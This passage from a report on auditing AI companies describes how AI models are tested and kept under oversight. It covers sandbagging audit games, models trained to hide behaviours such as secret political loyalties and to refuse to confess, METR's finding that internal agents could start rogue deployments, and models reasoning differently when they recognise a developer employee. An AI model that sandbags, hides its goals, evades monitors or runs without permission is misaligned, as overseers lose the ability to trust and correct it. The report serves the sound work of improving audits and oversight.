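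AI agents can make many more attempts. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) gave the same puzzle to an AI investigator, which found the underlying cause in 13% of its attempts. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Some models imitated a weaker model so well that the second team could not detect the sandbagging from their answers. Training the models on a single correct example brought out their full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement was not proof of sandbagging. This training is still useful to an auditor who needs to know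 only what a model can do, because it reveals the ability whether or not the model was hiding it.

*AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, which the models would not admit to when asked. How easy the models were to audit depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples, and training a model not to confess made the audit harder. An auditor's score on planted flaws is therefore a poor guide to its success at finding real ones unless the two arise in similar ways, and nobody yet knows which planting method most resembles the way real flaws arise. The coding agent's flaw would also be harder to find than most of these, because it appears only with folders of a certain kind.

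### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Most of a developer's forecasts concern failures common enough to count, and an auditor can use those forecasts to judge the method. Before release, the developer would give the auditor a sealed copy of its forecasts, its list of failures, the grader's instructions and the simulation. After release, the auditor would run the same grader on real conversations. With a sealed copy of the simulation, an auditor could have tested the GPT-5.5 forecasts even after OpenAI changed its method.

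Suppose the company gives 95% upper limits for 20 kinds of failure. About one of the real rates should exceed its limit. If five do, the limits are almost certainly too low, because good ones would fail that often only about 0.3% of the time. (This assumes that the forecasts' errors are independent. If one fault in the simulation affected all 20, five misses would be less surprising but still worth investigating.)

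An auditor can test a method for forecasting rare failures by applying it to a more common failure and giving the forecasters too few records to be likely to include one. Suppose the coding agent leaves temporary files behind in one task in 1,000, and the company has records of a million tasks. The auditor gives the forecasters only 100 of those tasks, which have a 90% chance of containing no failure. The forecasters have to estimate the failure rate from near misses, just as they would have to estimate the rate of a one-in-a-million deletion from 100,000 tasks. The auditor then compares their estimate with the rate in the full record, and repeats the exercise with other samples and other failures.

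Nobody should rely on the method for deletions if its estimates are usually wrong by a factor of 100. If they are usually within a factor of three, the method deserves some trust, but a rare failure can have a cause that no common failure shares. For example, studying how often a system leaves temporary files behind would not help forecasters predict whether it will delete photographs in a folder called "old_project".

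### What auditors need and what they get

Auditors need access to the model, its logs and the staff who know it for this kind of audit, as well as enough time and the freedom to publish. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, for example on whether monitors cover every internal use.

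On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised "employee-like access". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the principles OpenAI published later that month. Under these principles, assessors should be able to challenge the company's assumptions and look for risks it has missed. They should examine its safety cases, from training to public release, and check whether staff followed the conditions. They should also attack its safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning they know some of the internal details. OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish, and the right to request redactions.

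Three agreements show what auditors have received in practice.

| | METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | One-month assessment window, February to March 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Six people for four months |
| Models | Each company's most capable internal models | A handful, including at least one internal-only model | Selected released and unreleased models, and versions saved during training |
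| Records | Private information on abilities, internal use and monitoring | Selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | Training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Publication | No company could veto the report, but each could withdraw silently or redact | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. This conclusion depended on how the companies monitored their own agents, which METR could hardly have learned by testing released models.

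Companies' ability to withdraw silently is a serious weakness. If ten companies agree to an audit, three have serious faults, and two of those three withdraw, readers will see one bad result among eight companies instead of three among ten. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and thinks future assessments need clearer rules on disclosure.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which the nonprofit's staff can read models' raw reasoning but cannot publish results about internal-only models. Published results will therefore omit the internal-only stage, when several of this year's worst incidents happened. The OpenAI Foundation's board committee on safety will receive the full findings, which partly makes up for this restriction because the committee can question management. Transluce is also allowed to publish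 which requests for access OpenAI refused.

Interviews are harder to arrange than access to documents. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that giving an auditor a million documents is no better than giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He exaggerates, because an auditor with logs can test a monitor without speaking to anyone, but the auditor will not learn from the logs which manager staff are afraid to call at night.

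NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not already approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. This reply is reasonable for a pilot, but Altman had promised broader access.

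Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it may also exclude true statements about events that left no record. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential.

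Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's controls, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends on the fourth, because attempts could have gone undetected. A sensible first step would be to plant some attempts and check whether they are detected.

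Even full access might not show an auditor how a model usually behaves. Krywko reports that Transluce varied the information models had about the user while keeping the tasks the same. When the user was an employee of an AI developer, the models tended to respond more cautiously and reason longer. The effects were small on average, but the reasoning of newer models no longer showed that they had recognised the user. An auditor can partly avoid this problem by replaying ordinary customers' conversations instead of writing new ones.

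### Internal audit

A company can also audit itself. Internal auditors report to the board and are separate from the teams they examine, as in banks and most listed companies. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) consider how this might work for AI in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Internal auditors can see sensitive material all year with less risk of a leak, but they are less independent than outsiders. As a compromise, a chief auditor inside the company could bring in outside specialists.

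Auditors can check the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance. For the coding agent, these audits might cover its refusals, the snapshot program, and the duty engineer's authority to pause it. Model audits examine the source of the danger most directly, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest because attackers find new methods. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid longer because companies seldom change who has the authority to make decisions.

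The paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. An auditor who tested once a year would miss about two of every three releases. The coding agent's company would do better to stress-test the agent's permissions and snapshots before every release and review the company's chain of command once a year.

The EU's Code of Practice already expects its signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage the most serious risks properly, but lets them decide who does the work. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that such checks extended beyond models and security to how AI companies are run.

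### The rules in December 2026

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

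The auditors will therefore be in place a month before the standards are. That could be useful if they help write demanding standards, though they would later be auditing partly their own work. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

California and the European Union rely on law instead.

| | White House Accord | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Binding | Binding |
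| Main duty | Set up controls and hire an auditor | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| Who checks | An auditor the company hires | State officials, with help from whistleblowers | The European Commission or experts it appoints |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks and protects employees who report dangers. California's attorney general can sue violators.

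California's law does not require an independent audit. Officials can compare a company's conduct with its published framework, but this mostly checks procedures, and the company writes the framework itself and can easily follow a vague one. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models, and they list how much detail a framework must contain among the state's most important early choices.

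The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission can therefore insist on tests that METR or Transluce would have to negotiate. Its powers are less certain over a model that a company is still developing and has not put on the market.

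### Who audits the auditors?

Auditors who depend on the companies they examine have a reason to be lenient, even if they charge no fee, because a company can decline to invite them back. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, and METR relies on donations, although companies supply it with access and computing credits. Even so, METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report* that it needs good relations with companies, and that this affected how hard it resisted redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.

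Working inside the company could make this worse. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture", in which auditors come to think like the people around them. Keeping auditors outside would protect their detachment, but they would again have the limited access that made earlier tests weak. Rotating them every few months seems better, because a new team has no reason to defend what the previous one missed.

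Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and announces employee-like access for a team from METR, though Anthropic reserves the right to redact. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the important gaps, but readers could not check most of its reasons. A regulator with the full version could check them without revealing secrets to competitors.

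Government auditors can have conflicts of interest too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a US executive order under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for a dangerous cyber capability and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, assess the models before the agencies decide. This would remove one conflict and provide a second opinion, but it would take some extra time.

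The lack of common standards is a better reason for auditors to limit their claims than to delay their audits. They already have partial standards for describing their work. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessors should disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. Transluce will report its working conditions under a published standard called AEF-1. But nobody has agreed on how good a result must be, so an auditor can report that a monitor caught 18 of 20 planted deletions but cannot say that the company has passed.

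Standards could also reward paperwork rather than working controls. Governance audits are the cheapest kind, so a company that wants a clean report at a low price will ask for one. It could then get that report by writing excellent procedures for restoring snapshots, even if the snapshots do not restore. The auditor should therefore receive the company's list of controls and then choose which to test. Suppose four of the 40 controls on the list do not work. Testing 10 at random gives a 70% chance of including at least one of the four, and testing 20 gives a 95% chance. If the company chose the 10, it could leave out every control it had doubts about.
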